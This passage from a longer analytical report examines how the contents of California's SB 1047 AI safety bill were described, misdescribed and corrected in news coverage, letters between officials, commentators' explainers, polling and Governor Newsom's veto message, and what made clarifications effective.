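Wiener had explained the cost threshold and the meaning of perjury on 1 July, in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. Six news articles give a rough idea of how much of his explanation reached readers. They are a convenience sample of reports that describe the bill's contents and are available in full online. Only one was published before the letter, so they can't show whether the letter changed the coverage.

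The early article is Axios' *Industry brawls with lawmakers over California AI safety bill* (2024). Fortune published Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024) two weeks after the letter. Government Technology reprinted two San Francisco Chronicle articles as *Will California’s Proposed AI Models Act Stifle Innovation?* and *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. The others are the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) and Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024).

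| Article | Cost threshold | Limit on the shutdown duty | Perjury or jail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, 26 June | "Very high", no figure | Not stated | Only Wiener's denial that developers would go to jail |
| Goldman, 15 July | $100 million | Shutdown not mentioned | Perjury mentioned, not explained |
| Government Technology, late July | No figure | Stated, in Wiener's words | Not mentioned |
| Government Technology, mid-August | $100 million, and $10 million for fine-tuning | Shutdown not mentioned | Perjury explained wrongly |
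| Los Angeles Times, 16 August | Not mentioned | Stated | Removal reported, not explained |
| Roll Call, 8 October | $100 million | Not stated | Not mentioned |

Half of the articles gave the $100 million figure, and two said that the shutdown duty had a limit. None explained that perjury requires a deliberate lie. The Chronicle's mid-August article reported that developers "no longer could face perjury charges" if they certified a model as reasonably safe and it then ran amok. Even before, developers could have faced those charges only if they had lied.

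Goldman did read Wiener's letter, but the main thing she quoted from this official correction was its worst mistake, so her article in Fortune spread a new error. She wrote that he "insisted" the Attorney General could sue only if a developer had neglected safety "and if a catastrophe then occurs". Readers could see that this was Wiener's claim, but not that the bill then allowed large penalties even when nobody had been hurt.

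Reporters usually attributed predictions about startups and open models to the people who made them. That is the right way to treat a forecast, but it works less well when a claim can be checked against the bill's text. At a Y Combinator event in July, Andrew Ng compared the bill to making electric motor manufacturers ensure that nobody used their products illegally. "I would stop making electric motors," he said. The Chronicle printed this and Wiener's defence of the bill, but did not mention that the bill's standard was reasonable assurance, which was much weaker than Ng implied. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, listened to Wiener from the front row and told the paper afterwards that he still disagreed.

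Shorter summaries had similar gaps. In a July newsletter for Vox, Piper (2024) introduced the bill with the $100 million figure and a duty to be able to shut models off after a safety incident, without mentioning any limit on that duty. As late as 13 September, Tech Brew (2024) listed "building in a killswitch" among the requirements, although the August text had limited the duty to models the developer controlled. Politico had printed Wiener's own imprecise denial that the bill would send anyone to prison.

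None of the six articles carries a correction about the bill. Roll Call did print one, for misidentifying Marc Andreessen and his firm.

### Fei-Fei Li and the two replies

The article that officials cited most was Fei-Fei Li's *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024), which Fortune published on 6 August. Li was already a known opponent of the bill. She predicted that it would punish developers, shackle open source and cripple academic research, and the last two predictions depended heavily on the bill's "kill switch". She wrote that developers would worry that programs they had downloaded and built on "will be deleted".

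The ambiguous July wording on shutdown was still in force, so her worry about downloaded copies had some basis. But deletion went further than the duty, which was to be able to stop a model from running.

Li also wrote that the bill covered models that used a certain amount of computing power "or" cost $100 million to train, but a newly trained model had to meet both tests. She acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold and would be covered only if public investment grew a great deal. This was a reasonable point about the future, but it didn't support her claim that the bill would be a "death knell" for academic AI.

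Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, responded to Li in an open letter in his newsletter, quoting her claims one at a time and answering each with his understanding of the bill. He wrote that the bill dealt with specific catastrophes and did not require anyone to predict every use of a model. He also wrote that, "as I understand the latest version", the kill switch requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. This qualified statement fit the bill's text better than Wiener's assurances did.

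Marcus was less fair in complaining that Li had not made clear that most of the duties applied only to models costing $100 million or more. She had given the figure, though late in the article, and she wrongly used "or" when stating it. He ended by assuming her good faith and asking whether she would reconsider.

Bengio (2024) replied to Li in Fortune on 15 August, so his answer had a better chance of reaching people who had read her article. He said developers had to be able to shut down their models "but only if they are under their control". He presented this as a feature he welcomed and did not mention that Li had described it differently, so anyone who read only his article would not have learned that the rule was in dispute.

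Bengio was more candid than most supporters about open models. He wrote that compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models far more advanced than today's. His argument about oversight was weaker, because he praised the bill for relying on developers to assess their own risks, then said in the next paragraph that companies must not grade their own homework. He did not mention the outside audits, which would have resolved this.

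A note under Bengio's article disclosed that Wiener's office had facilitated it. Li's article had no note disclosing that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup, World Labs, as Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception*. Readers had a right to know about both connections, but neither shows whether an article described the bill correctly.

In Germany, Heise's *Godmother of AI worries about Californian AI law* repeated the kill switch claim as Li's view. Li's own article still had no correction in February 2026, and there are no reports that she has publicly changed her position on the bill.

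### Letters between Washington and Sacramento

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener the day after Li's article appeared. In the letter, which the committee's Democrats published, she said that the bill required companies to follow guidance from industry and NIST, the federal standards agency, and that this guidance "does not yet exist". She also wrote that developers would have to add kill switches that could turn off an AI system "at any time", and argued that no entrepreneur would build a product on such a system.

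The first claim was outdated, because the July text only required developers to consider such guidance. Her point about entrepreneurs was weak because many startups use a model through its developer's servers, and the developer could already cut off their access.

Wiener replied on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He wrote that her description of the shutdown duty was inaccurate and that the bill was "clear" that the duty ended once a developer no longer possessed the model. The July wording was less clear than he claimed, but the definition of a derivative model supported him, and he could have made a stronger case by quoting it.

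He corrected the less important part of Lofgren's claim about guidance, saying that NIST had published a detailed draft in July, though not a final version. But he did not say that developers only had to consider such guidance, which would have answered the objection.

He gave a better answer to her complaint that the bill ignored deepfakes and discrimination. He explained that Congress often combines many measures on one subject into a single package, while California's legislature usually considers them one by one, and he listed nine other AI bills that dealt with such problems. The explanation was useful to a member of Congress, who might well have judged a California bill by how Congress works.

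Wiener's reply made little visible difference. On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House urged Newsom to veto the bill. Lovely's article records them repeating the claim that companies would have to follow guidance that did not exist, and Roll Call quotes them repeating the complaint about deepfakes. They may have drafted the letter before anyone had read the reply closely.

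Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, replied the following week in an open letter on the campaign's website, SafeSecureAI. He called the guidance claim "incorrect on two counts", because the bill didn't require companies to follow the guidance and because NIST had released some in July. Wiener had missed the first point, and the second was too strong because the July document was only a draft. Gandhi also called the claim "outright false" without mentioning that it had once been true, and suggested that the representatives were echoing industry talking points. He could have explained the mistake with less offence by telling them which version of the bill they had in mind. He asked them to retract their opposition.

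By then Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo had dropped both disputed claims. Their letter of 19 August to the Assembly's speaker, which the House Science Committee Democrats also published, doesn't mention kill switches or compulsory guidance. In it they wrote that Wiener "made great improvements" and welcomed the new public reporting requirements. The committee's staff had written a memo on the amendments. The amendments probably did more than Wiener's letter to persuade the two members to drop the claims, and Gandhi's reply probably came too late to have any effect.

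The two representatives still opposed the bill. They now argued that the federal government should control the physical tools for making weapons, and that a dangerous model released in another state would reach Californians over the internet anyway. Wiener had already told Lofgren that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, so the second argument held only for developers that did no business there. The representatives also thought that states should defer to Congress on this subject, and no amendment to the bill could resolve that objection.

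None of the eight representatives is known to have withdrawn their opposition. When Newsom vetoed the bill, House Science Committee Democrats published a statement in which Lofgren praised him and again called for empirical evidence and federal action.

### How one article supported several others

Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against the bill on 16 August. Her statement, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, cites Lofgren's letter and the letter to Newsom, and refers "interested parties" to Li. According to Lovely, OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the representatives in its letter opposing the bill. The trade group NetChoice (2024) cited the House letter in a joint industry request for a veto.

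The well-known people who repeated a claim about the bill had not necessarily checked the bill themselves. Fortune (2024) accurately reported on 26 August that Pelosi and her colleagues sided with Li, but readers could reasonably assume from this that several people had separately checked the bill and reached the same conclusion. Lofgren's staff had done some checking, while Pelosi was mainly vouching for other people's work.

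Lovely's article, which he co-wrote before the veto, traces these citations well, and anyone can follow them. Its claim that Andreessen Horowitz started misleading statements which more reputable people then "laundered" is less well supported. Senate staff had already used the phrase "kill switch" in April, and Li and Lofgren could have got the idea from the staff's report, the bill's spring text or the press.

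Although the article is about false claims, it also repeats one by quoting Wiener's statement that the bill "has never required" developers to keep shutdown powers over derivatives outside their control. The spring text, read literally, did require this.

### The governor's complaint

Opponents were still sending Newsom outdated descriptions of the bill in September. In *Request for Veto* (2024), dated 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies said the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability", but the text on Newsom's desk required reasonable care.

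In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) did not mention jail, guarantees, kill switches or open source. His main complaint was that the bill focused "only on the most expensive and large-scale models", while smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous or more so. This, he wrote, could give the public "a false sense of security". Critics had warned for months that the bill would catch startups, but Newsom understood that it mostly would not and criticised it for that.

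Newsom largely judged the bill by its text, as Brookings had urged. But he mistakenly said the Board of Frontier Models would "oversee the development of these models", when the bill gave enforcement to the Attorney General. Roll Call described the board in nearly the same way.

Newsom's complaint about size was accurate. Under the final text, a small model trained on biological data could have been dangerous without being covered. The similar-performance test would have covered some smaller models, so dropping it in June to answer critics left the bill more open to his objection. But a gap in coverage is normally a reason to extend a law. Apart from his worry about false confidence, Newsom did not explain why the public would be safer with no binding rules for the largest models either.

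He also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The duties did depend on the model rather than its use, so a covered model that only sorted email would have needed a safety protocol. But those duties concerned catastrophes and would have had little to do with sorting email. In his comments on the message, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That summarizes the paperwork fairly but omits the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk.

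Newsom sided with Wiener against the House Democrats on whether California might need to act alone. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

### Accounts of the real reasons

Many supporters did not believe the veto message. Scott Alexander, whose Astral Codex Ten account of the campaign relies on anonymous sources who had backed the bill, doubted that anyone held the opinion Newsom gave. Hardly anyone had in fact opposed the bill in order to get small models regulated, but the California Chamber of Commerce had been calling it both too broad and too narrow since April, so Newsom did not invent the argument.

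One of Alexander's sources read the message more generously, as a preference for regulating what people do with AI instead of the models. This fits Newsom's remarks about "high-risk environments", and Howard and Ng had both asked for something similar. Alexander replied that a terrorist who fine-tuned an open model would not obey rules about its use, which is a good objection to the policy but doesn't show that Newsom was insincere.

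Alexander preferred a political explanation. The investor Ron Conway had helped organise technology companies against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom and had given $200,000 to the effort to defeat it. Conway "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047, and Alexander thought Newsom might owe him more than anyone else, but admitted he did not fully understand why Conway opposed the bill. His account establishes a motive and perhaps an opportunity, but nobody in it describes a conversation in which Conway or anyone else changed Newsom's mind. His sources were also on the losing side and may have known little about what happened inside the governor's office.

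Other accounts have the same limits. Lovely reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. The American Prospect found that three of the representatives who opposed the bill had received a total of more than $2.7 million from leading AI companies, investors and their employees, and that the House letter echoed industry language. The money and shared wording make influence plausible, but they don't show whether the representatives would otherwise have supported the bill. Lofgren, for example, may have opposed it because she preferred federal rules.

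Lovely's second article, *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, called national Democrats the industry's most powerful allies and gave Li much of the credit for helping them. On the day of the veto, the California Governor's Office named Li first among the experts who would help California develop rules for AI, in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). Newsom clearly valued her advice, but it is harder to say whether her article affected his decision, because he left its main argument out of his veto message.

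In 2025, MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* called it surprising how closely the principles in the draft report from Li's group echoed the final version of SB 1047. Wiener praised the draft. But a group report on general principles is weak evidence of what any one member thought about a particular bill. Li could have agreed with the principles and still objected to the duties SB 1047 based on them.

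## Which explainers the other side trusted

A good test of an explainer is whether people who rejected its conclusion relied on it anyway. They could do this publicly by citing it as accurate, accepting a correction from it, or using its account of the bill's text to argue for something else. Quoting an explainer to attack it doesn't count, and neither does praising its writer. Li, Lofgren and Pelosi cited their own side of the argument, which doesn't show that a supporter of SB 1047 would accept their reading.

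### Who cited whom

Most of the citations among prominent writers stayed within one camp.

| Who relied on it | What they relied on | How they used it | Across the divide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (for) | Mowshowitz's Guide and the campaign FAQ | Recommended them to reporters | No |
| Aaronson (for) | Mowshowitz | Sent readers to him for details | No |
| Ng (against) | Context Fund | Recommended its analysis | No |
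| Chamber of Progress (against) | Ball | Quoted his article on perjury | No |
| From the New World (against) | Context Fund, Howard's submission, R Street | Put them on a reading list | No |
| Andreessen Horowitz (against) | Wiener's July letter | Conceded that he was "generally correct" about perjury | Yes |
| Ball (against) | Mowshowitz on derivative models | Accepted his reading for the sake of argument | Yes |
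| Rozenshtein (against) | Mowshowitz on the veto message | Recommended it to listeners | Yes, but not about the bill's text |
| Mowshowitz (for) | Ball on AB 3211 | Checked the warning and confirmed it | Yes, but about another bill |

Readers who stayed within one camp could miss information. In August, From the New World recommended Ball's "excellent article" for a full list of the changes to SB 1047, but the article mostly lists the flaws he thought remained. *SB 1047 is Amended* itself refers readers to the news site TechCrunch for a broader summary of the bill.

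Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote an overview of the changes for the campaign website (Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*). From the New World mentioned the sponsor's summary only to call its heading "Elimination of the Frontier Model Division" misleading, saying the legislature had merely renamed the division as a board. The heading was accurate, because the July text already had both a division and a board, and the August amendments abolished the division and enlarged the board. Mowshowitz's Guide uses a list with the same heading, probably Calvin's, and calls it "good and accurate".

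### What Ball accepted from Mowshowitz

Ball and Mowshowitz had their most useful exchange in February, within days of the bill's introduction. In *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, Ball recommended his critic's newsletter and called him "consistently thoughtful and probing". He separated their disagreement about the bill from a deeper one about whether AI threatens human survival. He didn't expect either of them to persuade the other on the deeper question.

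Mowshowitz had argued that anyone building on an existing model would be fine. Ball was less sure, because the bill excluded "entirely independently trained" models from the definition of a derivative. He wondered whether fine-tuning Meta's Llama without Meta's help counted as independent training. He said he wasn't a lawyer and would assume Mowshowitz was right, but argued that permission to modify open models would matter little if nobody could release a new one to modify. He also admitted that he should have written that the bill could outlaw new open-source *foundation* models.

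This passes the test because Ball used the reading by Mowshowitz, his opponent on the bill, and still rejected Mowshowitz's conclusion. It doesn't show that the reading was complete, and by May Mowshowitz himself wanted the rule on derivative models changed.

Ball later corrected Rozenshtein, who was on the same side, on a podcast that Rozenshtein and colleagues recorded after the veto. Rozenshtein admitted that he liked open-source AI "almost on ideological grounds" and asked whether the bill had effectively banned its most advanced forms, citing the kill switch as one reason to think so. Ball replied that, to be fair to the drafters, they had removed that requirement for open-source models. "Good for them," said Rozenshtein. Frazier added that a company spending over $10 million on fine-tuning would still need to be able to shut down its own version.

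Supporters had been making the point about shutdown for months, but Rozenshtein, who had written about the bill himself, had apparently missed it. He accepted it at once when Ball made it. One conversation can't prove that this was because it came from Ball, but Rozenshtein had little reason to suspect Ball of making the bill sound harmless. Ball then said he still couldn't see how future open models could comply.

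### The warning about AB 3211

Buffy Wicks, the Assembly member who received Anthropic's July letter about SB 1047, authored AB 3211, a bill on labelling AI-generated content. The Assembly had passed it unanimously before Ball wrote about it in Hyperdimensional's *California's Other Big AI Bill*. He suspected that his own attention to SB 1047 had helped keep AB 3211 out of view.

The bill had no size threshold, so every developer of a generative model would have had to put a hidden, "maximally indelible" watermark in its output. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) also describes this duty. Ball gave the example of a graduate student whose model generates DNA sequences. The usual way to watermark text is to alter the choice of words slightly. Doing the same to DNA would alter the genome of an organism that someone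 might build.

He also thought the labels could help liars. Someone could strip the watermark from a fake video and upload it, and the platform would label it authentic. Websites could not have offered models for download unless the models added watermarks, so hosting almost any existing open model would have become illegal.

Ball wrote a second version of this warning, *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, for another newsletter, and Mowshowitz quoted it. Mowshowitz then went through AB 3211 clause by clause in *RTFB California's AB 3211* (roughly, "read the bill"). He called the bill "stunningly terrible" and concluded that the people raising the alarm had understated the problem.

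Ball had concentrated on the websites that host models, but Mowshowitz found a clause that threatened the models themselves. A system already on the market could stay there only if its developer met one of two conditions:

- build a decoder that could tell, with at least 99 percent accuracy, whether the system had produced a given piece of content;
- show "definitively" that the system couldn't produce anything a person might mistake for human work.

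Mowshowitz believed that nobody could do the first, that no useful system could meet the second, and that the clause therefore amounted to a ban on existing language and image models. The maximum fine was $1 million or 5 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever was greater. He estimated that maximum at about $7 billion for Meta.

Mowshowitz read the bill himself, and his reading differs from Ball's in places. Ball had quoted a clause requiring a public database of digital fingerprints for potentially deceptive output. Mowshowitz repeated Ball's warning about it, but his own walk-through doesn't include the clause. Half of the page he was reading was deleted text, so an amendment may have removed the clause.

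Mowshowitz and Ball also drew opposite lessons about SB 1047 from AB 3211. Mowshowitz compared the two bills to show how carefully SB 1047 was drafted, with its cost threshold and its definition of who was responsible for a modified model. Ball wrote that AB 3211, unlike SB 1047, was "not fundamentally wrong about anything". He agreed with AB 3211's aim and disliked its drafting, but he objected to SB 1047's aim of regulating frontier models at all.

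By late August the legislature had rewritten AB 3211 so that it no longer covered text, and OpenAI supported it. In *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, Mowshowitz went through the changes and called the new version a vast improvement, though he still opposed it. He also corrected himself about the decoder, after news emerged that OpenAI had a watermarking system it considered 99.9 percent effective.

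The episode is good evidence that Mowshowitz trusted Ball to spot a real problem. It is weaker evidence about SB 1047, because neither man had to abandon a position he had already defended. In his Guide, Mowshowitz credited the commentator Charles Foster with observing that AB 3211 had caused no uproar until Ball's warning, and attributed this to the bill being motivated by deepfakes rather than human extinction.

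### Anthropic, the committees and Charles Foster

Foster also helped Mowshowitz in June. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* credits him with noticing a change in the 5 June test for hazardous capabilities. The test now measured how much harder it would be to cause a disaster without a covered model that *didn't qualify for the limited duty exemption*, instead of without any covered model. For about two weeks, until the exemption disappeared, the bill contained roughly the comparison with safer models that Mowshowitz had asked for. Mowshowitz trusted Foster as a careful reader but doesn't say whether Foster supported the bill, so this may not be a case of trusting an opponent.

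Anthropic's letters came closer than any campaign document to satisfying both camps. Ball called the July letter "thoughtful" and "sensible". As an example, he cited on the podcast its complaint that the whistleblower rules were so broad they covered cafeteria staff. Mowshowitz thought the August letter represented the bill accurately, except that the word "halfway" understated how much Anthropic had won. By his count, the legislature had granted eight of Anthropic's fifteen requests in full and five in part.

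But Ball praised the July letter, which asked for changes he wanted, while Mowshowitz praised the August letter, which leaned towards his view of the bill. Other opponents reacted angrily to the August letter. One called for a boycott of Anthropic, and Garry Tan warned that its customers would notice how "decelerationist" it was. Frazier objected more generally that legislators and commentators gave far too much weight to whatever a few large AI companies said about the bill.

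Both sides cited the legislature's staff, though selectively. Mowshowitz pointed readers to the Senate Judiciary Committee's long report in May, and From the New World used the Senate Appropriations estimate of jail costs for a claim that the estimate couldn't support because it measured something else.

### A poll question both sides could sign

Polling on SB 1047 led to a small dispute over how to explain the bill, because pollsters have to describe it in a few sentences to people who have never heard of it. The American Prospect quotes Wiener's complaint that one question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, had also drawn criticism for its surveys.

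The institute's director, Daniel Colson, then developed the questions and wording of a new survey with Ball, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* gives the result as 62 percent in favour and 25 percent against. That is close to the institute's own July survey, which found 59 percent in favour and 20 percent against, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024).

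Ball's help with the wording is stronger evidence of agreement than a friendly citation, because he knew that the answers might embarrass his side. But it shows agreement only on a short description, and he and Colson could still disagree about how a jury would apply "reasonable care".

### Who changed their mind in public?

After the June amendments, Mowshowitz asked which opponents would change their minds, or at least admit that the bill was now narrower. By 20 August he had seen several former opponents say it had improved, and he knew of nobody who had gone from supporting it to opposing it.

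Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, changed his position the most. He had opposed the bill because he thought progress towards human-level AI had stalled and didn't want anything to slow it further. Mowshowitz reports that in August Knoop decided the bill was a "no op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. He thought it might reassure worried people and head off something worse, but he would still have opposed it if he had expected it to have any effect.

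Others were announcing a view more than changing one. Aidan McLau, a self-described libertarian who founded the startup Topology AI, joked that he was "coming out of the closet" as a supporter. He added that many of the opponents he had talked to were smart and patient. Elon Musk found it "a tough call" but thought California should probably pass the bill, and said he had wanted AI regulation for over 20 years.

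Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is harder to classify. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, written by supporters, lists him among those who had praised the bill. Coinspeaker's *Elon Musk Backs Controversial California AI Safety Bill amid Tech Industry Debate* reports that he replied to Musk by asking what evidence there was that the bill would restrict open weights. He offered a "charitable read", in which the aim was to require safety testing and stop the release of dangerous models. A Japanese report, bitbank's *イーロン・マスク氏とVitalik氏、米AI規制法案を支持*, adds that he liked having a separate category for critical harms. He approved of the bill's design, but his comments don't show that an amendment or an explainer had answered an earlier objection.

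The amendments could also weaken support, as they did with Greenblatt in June.

Scott Alexander was more pessimistic about opponents who had called the bill a plot by big AI companies to shut out competitors. OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed it, but he didn't think any of the opponents who had made that claim had admitted a mistake or even dropped the argument. His own change of mind in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* is the clearest case of an explainer persuading a doubter, though he had not been an opponent. Knoop and the opponents who softened were mostly responding to a weaker bill, so they may have learned from the explainers only that it had changed.

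### Why these writers and not others?

Legal skill explains little about which explainers the other side trusted. Neither Ball nor Mowshowitz was a lawyer, and both made legal mistakes that a lawyer would probably have caught. Law firms wrote more careful notes, but the leading commentators don't seem to have argued over them. Legal skill mattered more in the perjury dispute, where a16z's chief legal officer conceded a point that its public campaign had blurred.

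Financial independence doesn't explain this trust well either. Anthropic would have had to obey the bill, yet people on both sides found its letters reasonable. Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, gave up about $20 million in AI company shares after critics called them a conflict of interest, according to Alexander. But From the New World objected to the centre's donors, and giving up his own shares could not resolve that complaint. Financial ties may have made people distrust a document more reliably than independence made them trust one.

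A record of conceding points better matches who earned the other side's trust. Ball admitted a careless phrase, Mowshowitz changed his mind about derivative models, and Anthropic listed costs as well as benefits. But Wiener also conceded a good deal in his May letter and won over few critics, perhaps because concessions count for less when they come from the person asking for votes.

Agreement on other subjects was probably the main reason Ball and Mowshowitz respected each other. Ball noted in February that they largely agreed about housing and nuclear regulation, and Mowshowitz described the online debate as one between "libertarians and more extreme libertarians". Ball was praising Mowshowitz months before AB 3211 came up, so that episode may have strengthened their respect but can't have created it. Shared politics can't be the whole explanation, because From the New World was also hostile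 to regulation and dismissed the bill's defenders.

This evidence is not enough to rank the explainers by how much opponents trusted them. The sample is about a dozen people and organisations with large audiences, and Ball or Mowshowitz appears in most of the exchanges between the two sides. Writers also tend to link to what their friends are reading, so they may not have cited an explainer only because nobody sent it to them. A fair comparison would need every public link to each explainer over the same few weeks, sorted by the reader's position on the bill and by whether the reader accepted the explainer's account of the text. It would still miss people who never posted about what they read, such as a founder who stopped worrying after reading the Guide.

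## What made a clarification effective

A clarification can change what people write, what they believe or how they vote, and one of these can change without the others. If a founder stopped worrying about SB 1047 after reading Mowshowitz's Guide, the Guide worked, even though nobody else could see the effect. Zoe Lofgren wrote about kill switches on 7 August 2024 and had dropped the subject by 19 August, but she still opposed the bill. It is unclear whether she had changed her mind about the shutdown clause.

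Most of the evidence about SB 1047 concerns wording, because letters and articles leave a record. Much less concerns belief, and almost none concerns votes. Each of six explanations for why some clarifications were more effective than others fits one case but fails in another.

| Possible reason for success | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the statute | Lofgren and Eshoo dropped the kill switch claim after the August amendments | Critics repeated the claim after the June amendment narrowed the duty |
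| Giving one fixed number | Half of six news articles printed the $100 million threshold | Li gave the figure and still predicted a "death knell" for academic AI |
| Quoting the clause, with its date | Alexander compared Mowshowitz's account with the bill and came round | Senate staff corrected the "catch-22" from the dated text, and CalChamber repeated it the next day |
| Conceding what the critic had right | Wiener admitted that deliberate liars could be prosecuted, and Andreessen Horowitz accepted the rest of his account of perjury | Wiener's May letter conceded a good deal and won over few critics |
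| Speaking through a trusted messenger | Rozenshtein accepted the limit on shutdown as soon as Ball mentioned it | Bengio explained the same limit in Fortune, and Li's article stayed uncorrected |
| Arriving early | Wiener told Patterson at the June hearing that victims could still bring ordinary lawsuits | The April correction of the catch-22 did not stop the Chamber from using it in June |

### Changing the clause

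Unlike other explainers, Wiener could change a clause that people misread. After 19 August, his allies could answer the warning about jail by saying that the perjury clause was gone, which is quicker than explaining what perjury means. Even the trade groups that opposed the bill to the end acknowledged this change in their letter of 23 August.

The shutdown duty shows how an amendment can fail to end a disputed claim. The June wording was still ambiguous, so critics had some basis for repeating their claim. The August version removed the ambiguity, but Tech Brew still listed a "killswitch" in mid-September. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) summarises research showing that people often keep drawing conclusions from a false claim even after a well-designed correction. A reader who decided in spring that SB 1047 threatened open models could easily have kept that opinion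 after forgetting which clause led to it.

Amending a bill whenever people misdescribe it can also give opponents a reason to misdescribe more of it. Brookings thought that false claims about having to prove safety "likely played a role" in the removal of the reasonable assurance standard. If so, misdescribing the standard helped critics weaken it. Wiener may still have been right to accept the weaker standard, because developers gained some legal certainty.

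### Numbers, quotations and dates

The $100 million threshold got into press coverage partly because a reporter could state it in half a sentence. Explaining perjury takes longer, and none of the six articles did it.

But the number helped only if it answered the reader's question. Li was worried about what academics might train in future, and most people in an informal survey that Zvi Mowshowitz had heard about were not confident that the threshold was safe from being lowered. They needed to know that only a new law could lower it. Mowshowitz put this fact beside the number at the top of his Guide and repeated it further down. Repeating it was sensible, since research summarised in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* found that repetition helps fact-checks succeed.

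He also tried to answer fears of expensive audits by citing a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The market gave an 81 percent chance that an audit would be available for less than $500,000, or half a percent of the training cost of the cheapest covered model. But he described the market as "very lightly traded", and nobody could confirm the estimate by reading the bill.

Some evidence suggests that officials find the same fact more persuasive in one numerical form than another. For *What policymakers want* (2026), Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos surveyed 1,713 local government employees and officials across the United States. Participants compared pairs of invented programmes, with details varied at random, and chose which to recommend. They were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large benefit when its description gave the benefit as a percentage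 change rather than in percentage points or standard deviations. The form of the cost figures made little difference, so the study doesn't show that a dollar threshold is especially persuasive.

Quoting the clause mainly helps people who want to check. Alexander checked the bill and found enough in it to change his mind. The Chamber had access to the Senate staff's quotation and explanation but kept its own version.

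A date has the more modest use of telling readers when an explainer may no longer be reliable. None of the SB 1047 cases shows that a date changed anyone's mind. The Future of Life Institute's dated advisory was unusually accurate, but it might have been just as accurate without the date. Dates could at least have spared some people who had read an old version from being accused of lying.

### Concessions and messengers

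Wiener conceded only the part of the critics' perjury claim that was true. Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer may have agreed simply because the law was clear, but the concession left him less to dispute. In May, by contrast, Wiener had promised to improve the bill's wording. Such a promise gives critics a reason to keep up the pressure until they see the new text.

The Assembly committee's staff made the most consequential concession. They agreed with the Chamber about the exemption and removed it, as the Chamber had asked, but the Chamber still opposed the bill.

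Research on an earlier bill supports the idea that the source of a correction affects whether people believe it. While Congress was considering President Obama's health care reforms, Sarah Palin, a former Republican vice-presidential candidate, spread the false claim that they would create "death panels" to decide who deserved care. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2015) reports that statements from unlikely sources, such as a Republican correcting a rumour that hurt Democrats, could in some circumstances make people more willing to reject rumours about the reforms, whatever their own politics. *How to Handle Rumors*, a summary from the research network EGAP, also warns that repeating a rumour to debunk it can reinforce it.

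Ball was a credible messenger when he corrected Rozenshtein, because he opposed the bill and gained nothing by making it sound milder. Wiener's July letter lacked this advantage because he was the bill's author, and it was also weaker because it repeated his opponents' claims before answering them.

But in a survey experiment in Italy, reported in *Scientific Evidence and Belief Updating in Polarized Media Environments*, Bertoni, Falco and colleagues found that scientific evidence about disputed reforms made people's beliefs more accurate, largely regardless of the politics of the media source that carried it. The two results are compatible because readers can judge evidence about a reform's effects to some extent without trusting the newspaper, while few can tell whether a stranger's interpretation of a statute is right. The source probably mattered more for SB 1047 than it did in Italy,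 but nobody tested this.

Neutral sources can also make mistakes. In a 2025 report on the bill's successor, California State Assembly committee staff described the Board of Frontier Models as a new agency that would have supervised how companies built large models. This was wrong about the board's job, and Newsom had made the same mistake in his veto message, which the staff quoted in the next paragraph. Readers had good reason to trust the committee because it had analysed SB 1047 a year earlier.

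A clarification's effect also depends on the reader's political knowledge. Nyhan, Reifler and Ubel (2013) gave members of an internet panel an article on Palin's claim about death panels, and added a correction for some of them. The correction reduced belief in the claim and strong opposition to the reforms among people who disliked Palin and among her less politically knowledgeable supporters. But it made her knowledgeable supporters more likely to believe the claim and to strongly oppose the reforms.

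From the New World followed SB 1047's amendments closely enough to dispute a heading in the sponsor's summary, yet its articles remained as hostile as before. Other corrections may get a different reaction, but this result is discouraging for long annotated readings, because well-informed opponents are among the few people likely to finish them.

### Answering before the claim spreads

Wiener's exchange with Patterson shows the advantage of answering early. Patterson had a question about other lawsuits and got a short, correct answer before he had committed to a view. When Senate staff corrected the catch-22 claim in April, it was still early for most people, but the Chamber had already built part of its campaign around the claim.

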